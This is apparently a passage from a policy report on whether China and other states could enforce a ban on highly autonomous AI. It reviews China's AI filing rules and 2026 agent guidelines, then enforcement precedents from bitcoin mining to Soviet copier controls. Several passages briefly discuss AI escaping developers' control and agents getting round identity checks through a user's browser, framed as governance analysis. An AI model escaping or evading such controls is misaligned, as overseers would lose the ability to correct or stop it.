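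Companies apply through the local office, and the national regulator decides. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the regulator's officials also ask the models questions. Officials can ask the company where its data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. Article 19 of the Interim Measures obliges the company to help, but the public learns much less than the regulator does.

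Algorithm filing takes up to 40 working days, according to *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* by AppInChina, which sells services to companies entering the Chinese market. It gives no figure for the generative filing. Approval was slower at first. Some companies waited several months, and others looked at the requirements and switched to industrial uses of AI, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Although it is called a filing, it is effectively a licence for any company that cannot launch without it.

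After the launch, the company has to display the model's name and filing number. It needs a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. It should update the keywords every week and its test questions every month. It must repeat the safety assessment after any important change to the model. It also has to monitor its users, suspend those who keep entering illegal content, and report illegal activity to the authorities.

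### What the tests can detect

The tests are reasonably precise for their own purpose. With a sample of 1,000 questions, a model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has only about a 3% chance of passing, while one that manages 92% will almost certainly pass. Their weakness is that the company compiles its own question bank. The standard also suggests using such a bank to improve the model, so a good score may be partly due to the model having seen similar questions before.

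The tests would be of little use for a ban, because none of the 31 risks concerns autonomy. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are injuries to individuals, such as defamation. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields like medicine. A model that could copy itself to another server or work unattended for a week could still pass if its answers avoided these risks.

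Adding questions about autonomy to the test would not be enough. A censor can tolerate one bad answer in ten because keyword filters and human monitors will catch some of them. Preventing a loss of control over AI requires a far lower failure rate, which a test of this size can't establish. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 trials, we can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). At a 0.3% failure rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times daily.

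The standard is also formally a recommendation, although the regulator uses it to review applications. A note to the English translation, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expresses doubt that the stricter provisions can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Totals and penalties

The register has grown quickly. The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

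| Date | Generative services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and has accepted about 50 a month in 2026, so it is not using the procedure to limit the number of services. Counts that include the older registers are much higher. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* draws on more than 6,000 records of generative models up to November 2025, presumably because it also counts deep-synthesis algorithms.

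When a company breaks the rules, officials can warn it, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Other laws provide for fines and criminal penalties, and Article 20 lets the regulator have foreign services blocked. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, officials dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

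That is more than six times the number of services and apps that had completed a filing or registration by October. The comparison is rough, because some of the 14,000 may never have needed to file or register. Still, it suggests that the regulator can remove many products from the market within months, and that many had reached the market in breach of the rules.

Companies have most reason to fear suspension, because 10 million yuan is a small sum for Alibaba or ByteDance. But a laboratory that offers no service to the public has nothing to suspend. A ban would need other penalties for that kind of laboratory, such as seizing its chips or prosecuting its managers. China could impose these, but the filing rules do not provide for them.

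### Work that never reaches the public

The largest gap is in Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A company may therefore train any model, run it as an agent in its own offices and use it to design the next model without filing anything under the Measures. The Measures also do not cover military laboratories or services offered only to foreigners.

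A ban would have to cover the development of models before release, including those that are never released. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a company would break the rules by training a prohibited model, even if it never released it. China's regulator normally learns of a model when the company is ready to launch it, after the prohibited training has finished. If the danger is that an AI escapes its developers' control, that could also happen in a laboratory with no customers.

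The Chinese government could delete the exemption with a short amendment. Finding the exempted work would take longer, because companies with secret projects don't come to the regulator as companies launching chatbots do. Inspectors would have to start by tracing chips, electricity use and staff. China is better placed than most countries to do that at home, since state-owned companies run its electricity grid and telephone networks, but its internet regulator has experience in reviewing chatbot answers and would have to learn how to carry out these inspections.

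China's general rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, cover research even if it never leads to a product. They require outside experts to re-examine plans for highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings with risks to safety or health. More recent trial guidelines for AI make controllability one of the main criteria, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Ethics review is the closest Chinese rules come to checking autonomy before anyone builds the system. But an institution's own committee normally carries out the first review, which makes that review a weak safeguard against projects the institution's leaders want.

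### Training compute and published models

To enforce most of the proposed bans, a regulator would need to know how much compute was used to train each model. Application forms may collect some facts about hardware, but neither the Interim Measures nor the national standard imposes any duty based on the amount of training compute. DeepSeek-R1 would have exceeded MIRI's limit, but its training compute triggered no duties under the filing rules.

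This may change. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* says the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI legislation and lists computing power among the subjects. According to Merits & Tree's digest, the state planning agency said in July that it was speeding up a general AI law. For now, two democratic jurisdictions are ahead of China here. The European Union already makes developers report very large models, and a Californian law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to report to the state on their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

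The Interim Measures regulate services and don't mention publishing a model's weights. A company that offers a chatbot based on an open-weight model must still file or register it, but someone who downloads the model and runs it at home isn't providing a service. The downloaded model also comes without the approved chatbot's keyword filters and monitoring staff. State policy favours such releases, and the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) stresses the value of a flourishing open-source ecosystem. Worldwide downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion by July 2026, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry weekly from a national research centre. Many were probably automated or repeated, but even a tiny fraction would be too many copies to recall.

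Chinese officials have begun to worry about the risks of open weights. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of them, as Sheehan and Singer point out. It warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its only countermeasure is to better assess how security flaws spread from one model to others based on it, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Under a ban that restricted open weights, China would have to reverse a policy that has made its models popular around the world.

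China has rules for AI that runs on people's own devices, and they are more intrusive than anything MIRI proposes. When a model runs on a phone, the national standard requires the provider to activate it through official channels, screen its output against a list of keywords and keep safety logs that the phone can upload or export. In July 2026 the regulator announced seven filings for AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence (*关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), reposted by Sina). Officials could extend these rules to detect forbidden agents on phones. The rules would still miss a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model on a gaming computer, because no provider is involved in running it.

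### The 2026 rules on agents

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued guidelines to spread the use of AI agents, which they define as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The government wants agents used in 19 areas, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The goal is 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The guidelines' definition would also work fairly well in a treaty banning these systems.

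The guidelines distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's permission, and decisions it may make alone. The user has the final say over what the agent does. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to determine where companies may use agents and to require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the guidelines as high-level groundwork for later regulation.

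The most useful idea for a ban is an identity system for agents. The guidelines propose exploring platforms that would register agents under their developers' names. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that in June China published its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards". The standard is voluntary. If it became compulsory, and banks, shops and messaging services turned away any agent without an ID, it would be much harder for an unregistered agent to spend money or contact people. A determined user could get around this by having the agent operate an ordinary browser under the user's own account, so websites would also need a way to tell agents from human users.

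Large companies promptly obey narrow orders like these. New rules on humanlike AI, aimed largely at emotional dependence on artificial companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable the humanlike custom agents in their chatbots before that date. This is the best evidence that China could quickly remove a kind of AI from public use. But while anyone with a phone can see whether a chatbot still offers a feature, the public could not check in the same way whether ByteDance had stopped using agents in its own research.

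The voluntary commitments are weaker. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a code of self-discipline for agents, led by a research institute under the industry ministry. One of the code's eight commitments is to speed up the use of agents in manufacturing and commerce (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026).

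The government also wants agents for itself. The guidelines, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, promote their use in courts, public security and guiding public opinion. In April officials also blocked a foreign company's purchase of the Chinese agent developer Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. China Policy reads this as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. A government with these plans could more easily enforce a ban on private agents than comply with a ban on its own.

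### How Chinese firms stayed competitive

Chinese AI companies did well under these rules. When the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, the country's best models were far behind American ones, and the gap seemed likely to grow. By early 2025, DeepSeek's V3 could compete with the American models. Sheehan, who follows Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in June 2026 that China had largely caught up during four years in which it had the most burdensome AI regulation in the world. American companies had since regained some of their lead through better access to money and computing power.

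He does not claim that regulation helped. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build on a large scale. But he thinks officials limited the damage by how they regulated. They issued narrow rules quickly, reused the tools from each rule in the next, and left the details to technical standards that companies helped to write. (The organisations that drafted the current safety standard include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.) Officials who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned a great deal from years of meetings with the companies.

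This is good evidence against the claim Sheehan targets, that any regulation of AI means losing to China. It is less encouraging for a ban. The rules allowed rapid progress because they never tried to limit how capable a model could be. A company that made its chatbot's answers comply got access to hundreds of millions of customers, so it had a strong reason to cooperate and to show officials how its models worked. Under a ban, the same company would have to give up its most valuable line of research and would gain nothing by being open with the regulator. The officials' technical knowledge would still be useful, but they could no longer count on companies to volunteer information.

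The firms that switched to industrial AI in 2023 moved into a business that the public-service rules did not cover. Such rules can miss powerful agents, because firms can build them for factories and laboratories without serving the public.

### From censorship towards loss of control

Over the past two years, Chinese regulators have added rules on labelling, psychological harm and AI-related job losses, according to Sheehan. The 2025 framework also covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and AI that escapes human control. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first among its principles.

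Sheehan and Singer expected political content to remain the main concern of the binding rules, and the national standard supports this. But they think guidance becomes binding much faster in China than in the United States. The first version of the framework came out in September 2024. By January 2025, the same standards committee had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and within another nine months some of the labelling standards had taken effect. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. The grades would depend partly on how intelligent a system is, which is closer to what a ban would require than anything in the current tests.

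Beijing might therefore be able to write rules against dangerous autonomy within about a year of deciding it wanted them, but it doesn't seem to want them yet. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears about runaway agents overstated, because such scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access to other systems, and can switch it off. The guidelines on agents list loss of control as one of several security problems, along with data poisoning and privacy leaks. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as deploying first and governing along the way, which is roughly the opposite of a ban.

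### What a ban could use

| | What exists in China | What a ban would require |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be reused** | Registers of public AI services and of the apps built on them | The same information, to find companies that offer agents |
| | Powers to suspend services and block foreign ones | The same powers, to close public agents quickly |
| | Officials with years of experience of AI companies | The same people, with training in hardware and inspections |
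| **Must be adapted** | Safety tests of a finished model's answers | Tests for autonomy, and approval before training starts |
| | Voluntary identity codes for agents | Compulsory codes, or a refusal to issue any |
| | Logs and keyword filters in approved phone services | Detection of forbidden agents, though not on computers where users install their own models |
| | Ethics review of research, mostly by an institution's own committee | Outside inspectors with power to stop a project |
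| **Missing** | No filing under the Interim Measures for models kept from the public | Reports on unreleased models and on agents in internal use |
| | No duties that depend on training compute | A limit, and records of chips and large training runs |
| | No general restriction on publishing weights | Control over new open-weight releases |
| | No foreign access to military or security laboratories | Verification that the state itself complies |

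## How well national bans hold in autocracies and democracies

China could probably write rules against dangerously autonomous AI within a year, but it has found bans much easier to issue than to enforce. The closest precedent is bitcoin mining, which it banned in 2021. Like AI training, mining takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Few governments watch their populations as closely as China's does, yet five years later China is still the world's third-largest bitcoin mining country.

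### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that completes the next batch of transactions and earns new bitcoins, using machines that make trillions of guesses a second. Anyone can estimate the network's total speed, called the hashrate, from how often a miner succeeds, but locating the machines is harder. To estimate each country's part of the hashrate, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used location data from mining pools, whose members share their winnings.

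China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). The crackdown came that May and June. *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021) reports that Sichuan, one of the main mining provinces, told power companies to cut off every mine within days and ordered a "dragnet-style investigation" to find any others. The computing power used to mine bitcoin worldwide fell by 38% in June. In *Geographic shift*, Rauchs (2021) infers that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time.

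| Date | China's share of world mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% (reported) | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Early 2026 | 11.7% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The figure of zero understated how much mining continued. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month to explain the rebound in September. Many miners had probably kept working through the summer and hidden their locations. The fall in the world total was real, though, because a machine still adds to the network's speed when its location is hidden.

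The later figures come from an industry data service owned by the mining company Luxor and may not be strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at about 145 exahashes per second (EH/s, or billion billion guesses a second) in late 2025. That December, officials inspected mines in Xinjiang, and Jack Jianping Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, said that at least 400,000 machines had shut down and the network had lost 100 EH/s. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked this against data from individual pools and found a lasting loss of only about 20 EH/s. Much of the rest had come from American miners switching off during a cold snap. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) repeats the figure of 400,000 machines but also estimates that China lost 20 EH/s, leaving it with 125. Philpot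 puts China at 115 EH/s by June, and attributes most of the worldwide decline in 2026 to low bitcoin prices but also mentions continued enforcement in Xinjiang.

The ban clearly achieved something. China's share is about a quarter of what it was in April 2021, and the large, legal mining companies grew up elsewhere, mainly in the United States. But the network has expanded so much that China's miners now make nearly as many guesses as the whole world did in June 2021, when Cambridge's figures imply a total of about 120 EH/s. (Newer machines do far more with the same electricity, so they may use no more power than before the ban.)

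Some of the fall in Chinese mining in 2021 also happened because miners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or Texas and kept mining there. Developers could not escape a worldwide ban on autonomous AI by moving abroad, so they would have to stop or hide. The Chinese figures may therefore overstate how well a government can enforce a ban when people don't have that option.

### Why such a visible industry survived

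If Chinese machines average a plausible 25 joules per trillion guesses, 115 EH/s takes about 2.9 gigawatts. That is roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, but only about 0.25% of the electricity China uses, and miners spread it over many sites.

Officials could still find mines when they looked. Miners connect to pools over the internet, so investigators can trace an internet address to an electricity account. Jiangsu province identified some 4,500 addresses in 2021, and about a fifth belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). Neighbouring Zhejiang found 4,699 addresses. Its inspectors concluded that 34 state-owned bodies had been mining on purpose, according to a Forkast report that cited an article by the party's anti-corruption agency.

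Some officials protected miners. Xiao Yi, the party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi, gave a mining company money and cheap power from 2017 to 2021, while its machines used a tenth of the city's electricity. He passed the company off as a big-data business and told it to "put up a performance" for visiting inspectors (Shen, 2023, *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*). Prosecutors said he also had departments falsify statistics and reclassify the electricity (VOI, *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison*). A court jailed him for life in 2023, partly for taking about $17 million in bribes, most of which had nothing to do with mining. Most of his help to the company came before the nationwide ban, so the case mainly shows how easily a local leader can hide an industrial site from the central government.

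Ordinary miners risk much less. The government's September 2021 notice forbade new investment and raised electricity prices for existing mines, but it did not make mining itself a crime. Courts now refuse to enforce mining contracts. A miner who gets caught may lose the machines and the power supply, a modest penalty if inspections are unlikely and profits are good.

TheEnergyMag suggests, based on recent activity, that officials tolerated mines in remote parts of Xinjiang until their owners boasted about them on social media. If this inference is right, it counts against the theory that surveillance states enforce bans better. The police built Xinjiang's surveillance systems to control Uyghurs, and an official who wants the income from a mine has no reason to use them against its owner.

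Venezuela shows that a government can ban an activity and still carry it out itself. It reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, but mining there rose by about 20% between March and June. Philpot cites a specialist on the country who says the state does the overwhelming majority of it, using power that the national grid cannot take, while the authorities pursue private miners who draw on household supplies.

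### Regulators, mayors and campaigns

In 2025, a red-team study of ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, looked for where such a treaty would fail in China. It gives three reasons that fit the mining ban well.

Chinese regulators lack independence. ControlAI wants national AI regulators that can close projects, revoke licences and dissolve companies without political interference. In China, a regulator faces pressure from the central leadership, local governments and the companies they favour. The study's main example is the share sale of the payments company Ant Group in 2020, which regulators halted at the last minute after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. But in that case, political pressure made the regulators stricter. A regulator without independence may enforce a ban strictly while the leadership cares about it and neglect it once the leadership loses interest.

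Local incentives could also weaken a ban in China. Beijing relies on provinces and cities to carry out its policies, and their leaders win promotion largely by delivering growth, investment and prestige. An AI company or data centre brings all three. The study's examples are iFlytek, a voice-recognition company in Anhui, and the cloud-computing centres of Guizhou, a poor province that specialises in data centres. A mayor whose city has such a company or centre might delay an inspection or play down problems in a safety report.

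The third reason is campaign-style enforcement, which means short, intense crackdowns ordered from above, with laxer enforcement between them. The crackdown on miners in June 2021 and the Xinjiang inspections of December 2025 both look like this. Campaigns can be fast. Van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* describes how environment officials in Beijing summoned the mayor of Linyi in February 2015. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production, and it cut off electricity to a whole industrial park at midnight. A state that can do that could close every declared AI data centre in a week, but a ban would also have to hold in the years after the campaign ended.

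The study is short and relies mostly on analogy and invented scenarios. Researchers have tested the same mechanisms much more thoroughly in studies of air pollution.

### What happened when Beijing checked the air

In 2013 China began a five-year campaign against smog and gave local governments targets. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong, two heavily industrial provinces, under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and put off enforcement until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

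*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the best measure of the false reporting. It compares readings from just before and just after the central government replaced local reporting with automatic monitors in each city. Reported levels of PM10, a kind of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The air had not suddenly got worse, so the earlier figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35/135).

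Local governments then seem to have found a way to influence the new system. In late 2016 Beijing handed about 1,500 monitoring stations to six private firms it had chosen. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments started giving more contracts to the firm that ran their city's stations. After such a contract, pollution readings on the ground fell but satellite readings did not. By their rough calculation, this collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in the affected cities.

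Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, doubts that the evidence proves collusion. A city might hire the same firm for convenience, and if it moved polluters a few kilometres from a station, the satellite data might be too coarse to show the difference. But collusion certainly happened in some places. In Linfen, officials and contractors tampered with stations and lowered the readings by 30 to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people in 2018, and the former head of the local environment bureau went to prison for two years.

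China's central inspectors reduced pollution immediately, but the effect often faded. Karplus and Wu (2021), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, tracked sulphur dioxide at coal power plants during month-long inspections. Sulphur dioxide fell by 25 to 27% while the inspectors were in the city and returned to its old level about two months after they left. State-owned plants that outranked the city government were the quickest to go back to polluting, probably because their managers doubted that local officials would dare to punish them. This is the most worrying result in the pollution research for an AI ban, because the laboratories with the most to gain from cheating could well have protectors in Beijing.

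Other researchers are more positive. *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality?* finds lasting improvements, because the inspections pushed local agencies to do their routine work better. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* finds that they reduced three of six pollutants, the ones Beijing emphasised in its assessments, and calls their overall effect "rather limited". China's particle pollution did fall by roughly 40% in the decade after 2013, faster than most democracies have ever managed. This took years of repeated inspections and automatic monitoring, and problems remain. In June 2025 inspectors criticised three cities in Inner Mongolia and Shandong for letting in heavily polluting industries without limiting their capacity (Hou and Yuan, 2025, *Inspectors rip cities over air pollution management*).

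Local officials in democracies also game pollution monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs that someone was switching them off when the air was likely to be bad. They found clusters of monitors with such signs in 14 metropolitan areas. The problem can arise wherever the people who would suffer from a bad reading also control the monitor.

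### Telegram in Russia and satellite dishes in Iran

Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in April 2018, after the company refused to give the security service its encryption keys. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked more than 15 million internet addresses, many belonging to Amazon and Google. This disrupted online shops, games and other unrelated services, but Telegram kept working for most people, and even government departments went on using it. The regulator gave up in June 2020. By then, Telegram had about 30 million users in Russia, according to its founder.

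Russia has since become much better at restricting online services because a 2019 law requires network operators to install filtering equipment that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls centrally. Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter in 2021, blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022, slowed YouTube from 2024 until many viewers gave up, and restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025. Determined users still get through, but far fewer people use these services than before. Russia was an autocracy throughout, so regime type cannot explain why it failed in 2018 and did better later, while the filtering equipment explains much more of the change.

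Iran has banned satellite television dishes since the mid-1990s. Police have raided rooftops for decades, and in 2016 a state militia announced that it had destroyed 100,000 dishes and receivers. Around the same time, the culture minister said that about 70% of Iranians were breaking the law.

Iran's newer ban on satellite internet equipment has held better, at least by the number of users. A 2025 law punishes unauthorised use of Starlink, the American satellite service, with up to two years in prison, and smugglers face longer sentences. Iran has an estimated tens of thousands to 100,000 terminals for 90 million people. A terminal costs much more than a television dish, has to be brought in from abroad, and transmits a signal as well as receiving one. Still, when the government cut off almost the entire internet during the protests of January 2026, it could only partly jam Starlink, and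 people used it to send out news and videos.

The Starlink ban has kept most Iranians off the service, but it has not stopped secrets from leaving the country, because a few users are enough to send them out. If a single copy of an AI were dangerous, a ban on it would have to stop even a few violators, which is much harder than stopping most people.

### Handguns in Britain

In March 1996 a man with legally owned handguns killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. Parliament passed two laws in 1997 that banned private ownership of nearly all handguns in Great Britain. Owners handed in about 162,000 of them over the following months, and the government paid roughly £90 million in compensation.

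Owners had needed a police certificate for their handguns since 1920, so officers knew who had which guns. They could compare their records with what people handed in and visit anyone who had not turned up, so they did not need to search homes at random or read anyone's letters. Compensation also gave owners a reason to cooperate, and there were only about 57,000 of them.

The ban worked much less well on guns that had never been on the register. Recorded crimes with handguns in England and Wales roughly doubled between 1997–98 and 2001–02. Some of the rise was due to changes in how the police counted crimes, and the numbers later fell, but criminals still had handguns. They had mostly bought them illegally, so the register didn't help police find the guns.

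New Zealand, also a peaceful democracy with capable police, shows how much the register mattered. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, it banned most semi-automatic weapons and offered to buy them back. But it had licensed gun owners without recording most of their guns, and estimates of the number of newly banned weapons ranged from 55,000 to 240,000. Owners handed in about 56,000 in the main buyback, so the police could not tell whether they had nearly all of them or less than a quarter.

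### How AI development compares

These cases are too few, and too different from one another, to show whether autocracies enforce bans better on average. They do suggest that regime type matters less than four other things, which vary a good deal between kinds of AI work:

| | Large training runs | Agents on commercial servers | Models on home computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials see it? | Yes, from buildings and electricity use | Only with the host's help | Hardly at all |
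| Is there a list already? | Partly, in sales and electricity records | Yes, in customer accounts | No |
| Does the state have the skills and equipment? | A few states do, but no agency has inspected on this scale | Mostly in countries with large cloud firms | No |
| Do local officials gain from violations? | Yes, through investment and jobs | Yes, through local firms | Rarely |

Large training runs most resemble Chinese cryptocurrency mining farms or coal plants, in that officials can find them easily but powerful people may prefer that they didn't. Training runs are hard to disperse, however, because their chips have to exchange data all the time. Mining machines work independently, so a miner can split them between many sheds and lose nothing.

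The 2.9 gigawatts that China's miners use without permission is still alarming, because it could run around two million Nvidia H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including server and cooling. A thousand would be enough to break MIRI's limit in a month. Electricity use is therefore a good clue to violations only if whoever monitors it wants to enforce the ban.

Home computers are closer to the satellite dishes in Iran, which were cheap, common and useful to their owners, and an AI model is easier to hide than a dish. Iran's government banned dishes for decades and readily raided people's houses to find them, but the ban did not work.

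Registration is the one advantage a government can create fairly quickly, and both autocracies and democracies can do it. It works best before a ban, while owners have nothing to hide. China's AI registers list public services rather than chips or training runs, so they would not help enforce an AI ban the way British firearm certificates helped enforce the handgun ban. The United States has no national register of AI chips either, though Nvidia and the large cloud companies know where most of the chips went.

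Local officials would probably have more reason to shelter AI than they had to shelter bitcoin mining. Beijing regarded mining as a waste of electricity that did little for the economy, yet some provinces sheltered it. AI is a national priority, and cities compete to attract it. A central government that feared losing control of AI might push harder than it did over electricity, but it would be asking mayors to close companies it had told them to cultivate. American governors have given data centres generous tax breaks and would also be reluctant to see them close. But they would find it harder than Xiao did to falsify electricity figures, because local newspapers, opposition politicians and power companies' shareholders could all investigate.

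## What Soviet-bloc controls on typewriters, copiers and computers achieved

Soviet-bloc governments spent decades trying to control machines that anyone could use to spread ideas, first typewriters and duplicators, then photocopiers, and later computers. This is the closest precedent for an authoritarian state restricting a general-purpose information machine. The police had informants in most workplaces, the courts were obedient, and the state owned nearly every office and shop, yet the results ranged from almost complete success in Romania to open failure in Poland.

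### Romania's typewriter decree

Romania's Decree 98 of March 1983 covered typewriters, copying machines and the materials needed to reproduce writing. It took effect on 28 April, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Private citizens could not own copying machines, and they needed a permit from the militia, the ordinary police, to own a typewriter. The militia also had to approve any purchase or inheritance of a typewriter. Lending or renting one out became illegal, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Romania* (1989), which misdates the decree to 1985.

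Typewriter owners had to take their machines to the police station and leave a sample of the type. Each typewriter's letters wear and shift slightly differently, so an examiner can often match an anonymous leaflet to a sample. Owners went back every year to show that nobody had altered the keys, according to a 1986 account on the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's website. They also had to explain why they needed a typewriter, and shops did not sell typewriters, according to the Associated Press's *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014).

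The police could refuse a permit to anyone they considered a danger to public order or state security. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), a fiercely anti-communist émigré magazine, reported that the police confiscated these people's typewriters without compensation. The severe penalties were in the criminal code, which punished "propaganda against the socialist state" with 5 to 15 years in prison, and the decree mainly made it easier to find the person to charge.

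Underground publishing was weaker in Romania than in other communist countries. Radio Romania International attributes this to Romania having the most repressive political police in the bloc. Radu Filipescu, a young engineer, avoided typewriters and printed leaflets against the dictator Nicolae Ceausescu on equipment he had made himself. The police arrested him in May 1983, and he served three years of a ten-year sentence. In January 1989 the police arrested several journalists for producing pamphlets, and were reportedly still holding them in July.

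It is hard to say how much of this silence the decree explains, because Romanians already had plenty of other reasons to be afraid. The secret police had broken up *Ellenpontok*, a Hungarian-language underground journal, in 1982. Registration was not new either. CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950), an unevaluated intelligence report, describes an earlier order to register typewriters and duplicators with the militia. Yet Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) listed the 1983 rules as new restrictions, so the old ones had presumably lapsed or proved too lax.

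The decree also left other channels open. In March 1989 six former senior communists criticised Ceausescu in an open letter, and a single copy was enough to reach foreign radio stations. The workers who attacked the party headquarters in Brasov in 1987, after a pay cut, did not need leaflets to organise. Romanians with video recorders watched smuggled Western films. According to The New Republic, one translator, Irina Margareta Nistor, dubbed more than 3,000 of them between 1985 and 1989.

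### Locked copiers in the Soviet Union

Soviet citizens could own a typewriter without a permit, but offices and shops had to give the KGB a type sample from every machine. *Eroding the Soviet “Culture of Secrecy”* (Mikoyan, 2001) describes a case at a Moscow research institute, where the KGB traced an illegal socialist journal to the typewriter of the director's secretary, who had let her son-in-law use it. He and his friends had made only a few dozen copies, but five or six young people went to jail for a year.

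Sergo Mikoyan edited the magazine *Latin America*. His father had been one of Stalin's ministers and later the Soviet Union's formal head of state. The typewriter Mikoyan kept at home was the only one he knew of that the KGB could not trace, because an East German factory had given it to his father.

From the early 1960s, the authorities applied similar rules to photocopiers. Mikoyan needed signed permission from the institute's director or deputy director to copy an article, until they let him sign the forms himself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* reports that a Soviet newspaper kept its six Xerox machines in a back office and had a senior editor check whatever the staff wanted to copy. The American journalist who described this in 1987 avoided the rule several times by smiling at the clerks, and her Soviet colleagues avoided it by going in after hours.

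Mikoyan calls the usual standard "not allowed but possible". At his institute, someone bribed the printing staff to copy philosophy and the songs of Vladimir Vysotsky. The bribes went up after the director found out and gave strict orders to stop it. KGB officers also tested printing offices by trying to get in without a pass. They often got in and used the machines, and the officers' superiors then came to reproach the staff for carelessness.

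People constantly evaded the controls, but mostly to copy harmless material. Mikoyan knew of no politically dangerous text that came out of his institute's printing section. Clerks would copy songs for money but apparently wouldn't risk prison by copying a manifesto. The interior ministry lifted the restrictions on copiers in 1989, when Soviet newspapers were already printing material that people had recently been imprisoned for typing.

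### What survived and what did not

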